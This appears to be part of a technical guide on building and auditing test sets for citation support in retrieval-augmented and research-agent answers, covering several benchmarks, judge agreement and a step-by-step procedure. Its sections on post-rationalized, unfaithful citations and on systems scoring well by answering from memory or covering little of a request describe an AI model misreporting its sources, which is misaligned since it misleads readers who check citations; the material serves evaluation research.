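The newest models used to build the seven datasets date from 2023. Most answers in the datasets are short and draw on a handful of passages, while a 2026 research agent may make a hundred search calls and write a long report with citations throughout. The questions, answers and labels have also been public for years, so a recent evaluator may have been trained on them.

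An old dataset can still be used to identify a weak evaluator, but an evaluator's scores on it may not carry over to a current system. A tester can check this by having people label about 200 claims from the current system and comparing the evaluator's judgments with those labels. If the evaluator's false positive and false negative rates differ from its rates on the old dataset by more than chance would explain, the tester needs new data.

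### Generating the evidence from a knowledge graph

The easiest way to get many labelled examples is to choose each label first and then write evidence to fit it. Hu and colleagues did this for CAQA, the benchmark with four types of support described earlier. A program built its 161,174 examples from the large knowledge graph Freebase and two existing sets of questions about it.

| Label | What the program does to the facts | Share of examples |
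|---|---|---|
| Supportive | Keeps them all | 29% |
| Partially supportive | Deletes some of them | 21% |
| Contradictory | Replaces the answer with another of the same type | 27% |
| Irrelevant | Uses other facts about the same subject | 24% |

No human annotation project could afford this many examples. The builder also knows which fact is missing from a partially supportive citation, and can generate a new test set from another graph if models have trained on the old set.

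The main drawback is that the examples are less realistic. Most of the citations have around 25 tokens and few have more than 60, whereas the evidence in ExpertQA averages about 500 words or tokens. The labels also depend on assumptions about the facts. Replacing an answer creates a contradiction only if the question has a single right answer. In one published example of a contradiction, George Pal is the director of *Puppetoons* in the answer, and Arnold Leibovit is the director of *The Puppetoon Movie* in the citation. These could be different productions, so a careful rater might choose "irrelevant".

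Hu and colleagues had people relabel 300 examples. The evaluators' scores on the human labels correlated at 0.97 with their scores on the automatic ones, but this doesn't show how many individual labels were right. In a separate check, two annotators read 100 texts that ChatGPT had written from graph facts. One judged that 92 stated all the facts correctly, and the other judged that 95 did.

The training results are a stronger reason for caution. Vicuna-13B, an open language model, labelled 93% of CAQA's test examples correctly after training on CAQA, but only 38% of 215 hand-labelled cited answers from another benchmark. A version of the same model trained on other attribution data scored 36%. The model had probably learned more about how the program makes its examples than about how to judge citations. Generated cases are therefore useful for finding the kinds of reasoning an evaluator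 fails at, but a high score on them is weak evidence that it can judge real answers.

### How much text a citation should cover

A system can cite a single sentence, a paragraph or a whole page, and the builder of a test set usually decides which. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* tests the effect of this choice on four open models, which answered 585 questions about long documents. The researchers split each document into numbered blocks of *k* sentences, with *k* ranging from 1 to 32, and had the models cite blocks by number. Larger blocks contain more text, so the comparison covers only statements that cite a similar total number of sentences:

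*V* = number of cited blocks × *k*

A language model judged the 60,976 statements. In all 16 combinations of model and citation length, at least one larger block size gave a higher citation F1 than single sentences or the smallest blocks available. The best size was four to eight sentences in 12 of the 16 combinations. Block size had little effect on how correct the answers were.

Part of this gain comes from how the paper calculates precision, which is the share of cited blocks that contain relevant information. Suppose three of eight neighbouring sentences help support a statement. A model that cites the eight sentences separately has a precision of 3/8, while a model that cites them as one block has a precision of 1. With full recall in both cases, citing the block raises F1 from 0.55 to 1, although the reader gets the same text.

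The comparison also mixes easy and hard statements. Among statements that cited 8 to 15 sentences, F1 for Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.37 with single sentences to 0.67 with blocks of eight. With blocks of eight, every statement in this range cites exactly one block, while with single sentences, the statements cite almost ten sentences on average. A statement that needs so many citations is probably harder to support.

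Even so, the choice of unit can change how systems rank. Among statements that cited 16 to 31 sentences, the smallest model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.54 with blocks of two, while the two largest models scored 0.40 and 0.39. With blocks of four, both larger models overtook it. A builder who wants to compare systems should use the same unit for all of them, preferably a paragraph, and have raters mark the supporting sentences inside it. The builder can then use those marks to recalculate the scores for smaller units.

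### Judging a citation against everything the system retrieved

Raters in the older datasets usually saw only the sources that an answer cited, so they could not tell when a better source was available. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an explanation of inertia that cites a science-fiction film script. The script may support the explanation, but a physics book would be a better source. A source that only partly supports a sentence may still be the best one available.

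For their test set, CiteBench, they took 300 questions from existing collections and had four models answer each from ten retrieved passages. Annotators read all ten passages and then worked through each of the 1,200 answers in three steps:

1. They decided where each statement came from. They traced 87.0% to the passages, 9.3% to earlier parts of the answer, 3.1% to the model's own knowledge and 0.6% to the user's question.
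2. For statements from the passages, they corrected the citations, for instance by deleting a misleading one or adding a more credible one. They left a citation as it was in 67.8% of these decisions and added missing evidence in 11.3%.
3. They rated the citations for each of these statements from 1 to 5. The top rating went to 62.0% and the bottom one to 10.3%.

Three people judged each answer independently. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.98 for the origin of a statement and 0.77 for the rating, so agreement was high even on a five-point scale.

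AutoAIS recall correlated at only 0.22 with human ratings of whole answers, compared with 0.67 for Xu and colleagues' GPT-4o-based evaluator. But those ratings also cover redundancy and credibility, which AutoAIS isn't designed to measure, so the low correlation doesn't show that AutoAIS measures support poorly.

CiteEval does not rate statements from the model's own knowledge, because none of the retrieved passages could have supported them. One example is the molecular formula of phenol, when the passages give only its molar mass. Under the rules of the Stanford audit, the same statement would need a citation and would count as a failure. A system could improve its CiteEval score by writing more from memory, so a test set with this rule should report the share of statements exempted for each reason.

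Citations can also support the wrong part of a sentence. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* gives an example in which the question is how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. All five citations in the answer are attached to the word "novel" and the title, leaving "three months" uncited. If every citation were correct, precision would be perfect, but the reader still could not check the one fact the question asked for. Raters could catch this problem by marking the words that answer the question.

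### Testing whether a claim is too strong for its source

A source can be about the right subject and still be too weak for the claim. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, test this with pairs of claims. Both claims in a pair cite the same passage. One keeps to what the passage supports, and the other goes further in one respect. The benchmark, ForceBench, covers five kinds of overstatement (the example for time is invented):

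| What changes | Claim the source supports | Claim that is too strong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | A drug is associated with a side effect | The drug causes the side effect |
| Certainty | Men may have been more susceptible to a plague | Men were more susceptible |
| Scope | A treatment result for children with prolonged seizures | The same result for patients of any age |
| Time | In 2019, visitors could climb the lighthouse on Sundays | Visitors can climb the lighthouse on Sundays |
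| Number | One Ebola patient typically infects 1.5 to 2.0 others | One Ebola patient infects 2.0 others |

An evaluator fails a pair if it scores the stronger claim at least as high as the weaker one. Two annotators reviewed every candidate, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.78 (another measure of agreement that allows for chance). After further checks, 229 pairs remained, and the main test uses 198 of them.

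Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, failed 47.2% of the time when asked only whether the passage supported the claim. When asked whether the claim was stronger than the passage justified, they failed 24.5% of the time. Listing the five kinds of overstatement in the prompt did not change this rate. With irrelevant criteria in the prompt, they failed 50.9% of the time, so the improvement came from the question about strength and not just from a longer prompt.

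A plain count of shared words failed on only 32.8% of the pairs, a lower rate than the models had with the ordinary prompt. Counting ties as failures favors this method, because word counts are seldom exactly equal, while a model that chooses between full, partial and no support can easily give both claims the same label. Still, an evaluator that gives both claims full support cannot flag the stronger one for the reader.

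Wang and colleagues looked for passages that were easy to overstate, so the 47.2% is not an error rate for ordinary claims. Some of their passages also came from AttributionBench, ExpertQA and AttributedQA, which models may have seen. The method is easy to repeat with new material. A builder can take supported claims from a current system, strengthen one word or number in each, and have two people confirm that the source no longer supports the result. With 200 pairs, the margin of error for one evaluator's failure rate is at most seven percentage points.

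### Separating broken links, irrelevant pages and unsupported claims

Research agents' reports cite live web pages, so a citation can fail because its link doesn't open. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) scored three properties separately: whether the link opened, whether the page was about the same subject as the claim, and whether it supported the claim. They call the third score factual accuracy, but it measures attribution. A program extracted the citations from each report, and a language model judged the pages.

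These are the results, in percent, for five of the 14 models:

| Model | Link opens | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

Fewer than half of GPT-5.4's citations support the claim, but a reader who clicks on a few links and glances at the pages would find almost nothing wrong. A single label for all failures would not show how many are this hard to notice.

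Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls an agent could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still opened and led to relevant pages. The paper attributes the drop to the models mixing up facts when they have to combine many sources.

Some features of the method probably lower the support scores:

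- If a passage has one citation at the end, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it, even if the model meant it only for the last one.
- The judge checks each source separately, so a claim that needs two sources fails with both.
- The relevance judge saw only 5,000 characters of each page. If the support judge had the same limit, it would have missed anything further down.

The samples may also be smaller than the 130 questions the paper lists. The share of questions for which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of 1/30. Claude Haiku 4.5's 83.3%, for example, matches 25 of 30 questions but no whole number out of 130. The researchers adjusted their judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts but do not report its error rates, so readers cannot correct the scores with the formula given earlier. The differences between the three columns are large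 enough to hold despite these problems, but the exact support percentages are much less certain.

### Human and model judges at TREC

TREC's retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) track offers the largest comparison of human and model judges on recent cited answers. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports judgements on 45 submissions. The questions came from Bing's logs of about July 2024, shortly before the research groups submitted their answers, so it was unlikely that a model had trained on the questions. As in AttributedQA, all systems had to cite passages from the same fixed collection.

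People judged 6,742 sentence-passage pairs from scratch. For another 4,165 pairs, on different questions, they first saw GPT-4o's label and could correct it.

| Judge | Full support | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, from scratch | 40.8% | 24.5% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o, same pairs | 46.1% | 35.9% | 18.0% |
| People who saw GPT-4o's label | 43.5% | 25.8% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4o, same pairs | 49.1% | 31.9% | 19.0% |

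People and GPT-4o chose the same label for 56% of the pairs that people judged without seeing the model's label. With these label shares, chance would produce about 34% agreement, so the agreement corrected for chance is only about 0.33. When people saw the model's label, they agreed with it 72% of the time. The questions were also different, which may explain some of the increase, but people probably deferred to the label too. Showing raters a model's labels saves time, but it would bias a test set towards evaluators that resemble that model.

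Another person re-judged 537 of the disputed pairs. Among those from the first condition, this person agreed with GPT-4o in 51% of cases and with the original rater in 31%, and chose the remaining label in the rest. Thakur and colleagues conclude that a model can be a reliable alternative to human judges, but the evidence for this is limited because it comes from one person and only from disputed pairs. The evidence does show that a single human judgment is a poor standard. Raters had overlooked supporting sentences in the middle or at the end of passages, and sometimes seem to have relied on what they already knew. GPT-4o tended to miss details at the end of the answer sentence and to give partial support to passages that were only on the same topic.

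A second model is not an independent check either, because two models may agree by making the same mistakes. On the disputed pairs, Llama 3.1 had a kappa of 0.60 with GPT-4o, compared with 0.29 for the new human judge.

For 2025, Upadhyay and colleagues replaced the short questions with requests of several sentences, such as one about pay, inclusion, business and training in sport. Answers could have up to 400 words. Assessors judged support and also how many of a request's subtopics an answer covered. The support scores here are weighted recall on 17 requests, and the coverage scores are for 22:

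| Submission | Support | Subtopics covered |
|---|---|---|
| no-llm-refined | 84% | 16% |
| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 79% | 40% |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 37% | 65% |
| Kun-Third | 36% | 70% |

In the fully manual assessment, the submission with the best support covered the least of the requests. A test set for long reports therefore needs a coverage label, or it will reward systems that write a few safe sentences and leave most of the question unanswered.

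### Why support does not show that the system used the source

When asked for the capital of Germany, a model can write "Berlin" from memory and then cite a retrieved document that contains the same answer. Its text and citation would be identical if it had taken the answer from the document. Raters would label the answer as supported in both cases, and adding more raters would not help distinguish them.

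*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement. To be faithful, the citation must also point to a document that the model retrieved and that had a causal effect on the statement. The paper uses "post-rationalization" for choosing a source to fit an answer the model already had. In its experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

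Correct citations are enough for someone who only wants to verify a sentence, but predicting what a system will do when its sources change also requires knowing whether its citations are faithful. A medical assistant that answers from memory and cites the current guideline will look reliable until the guideline is revised, and may then keep giving the old advice.

A builder can test for this by changing the evidence and running the system again, for example by changing 1931 to 1934 in the passage about the Port Ellery lighthouse. If the answer changes to 1934 in most of several runs, the passage influences it. If the system still answers 1931 and cites the altered passage, it is not following its source, at least when the source conflicts with the model's memory. That result is weaker evidence about the original answer, because the model may have read the passage both times and rejected the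 altered date as implausible. Obscure or invented facts work best because the model has no memory of them.

### A procedure for building the set

1. **Collect new questions and run current systems on them within a few days.** Keep the labels for part of the set private, so that later evaluators cannot train on them. Record refusals as well as answers.

2. **Save every cited page when the system answers.** Store the text, a screenshot, the address and the time. Give broken links their own label, because raters have nothing to judge.

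3. **Record what the system read.** This includes retrieved passages that it did not cite and any summaries that it wrote from. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* shows how much this can matter. With one summarizing method, citation precision was 0.86 against the summaries and 0.12 against the original passages, according to an NLI model that nobody had checked against human labels. With a method that selected whole sentences, the two figures were equal. Commercial engines do not reveal what they read, so their records should mark this field as unknown.

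4. **Keep the surrounding sentences.** Store each claim with its full answer, and each excerpt with its page title and neighbouring paragraphs. If raters judge whole pages, evaluators need the whole pages too.

5. **Take a few claims from each of many reports.** Claims from the same report are not independent. If *n* is the number of claims, *m* the number from each report and *ρ* the correlation between labels within a report, the sample is worth about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent claims. With *ρ* at 0.1, 2,000 claims are worth about 340 if they come from 40 reports, and about 1,050 if they come from 200 reports.

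6. **Have at least three people judge each claim independently.** They should not see any model's verdict. Ask for full, partial or no support, and record contradictions separately. Publish every rater's verdict along with the majority label, so that testers can find the claims on which people disagree.

7. **Put deliberately difficult cases in a separate part.** Overstated claims, altered passages and examples from a knowledge graph are useful for diagnosing an evaluator, but mixing them with ordinary claims would distort the system scores.

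8. **Publish the natural label shares.** If few claims are unsupported, a builder can use an evaluator to find more of them, but has to correct for this afterwards with the same weighting as in the label audit. Suppose an evaluator flags 1,000 of a system's 10,000 claims. Raters label 300 flagged claims, of which 150 are unsupported, and 300 others, of which nine are unsupported. The test set is then 26.5% unsupported, while the estimate for the system is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 3%, or 7.7%. Anyone who uses the set needs both figures, and the sampling rate for each group.
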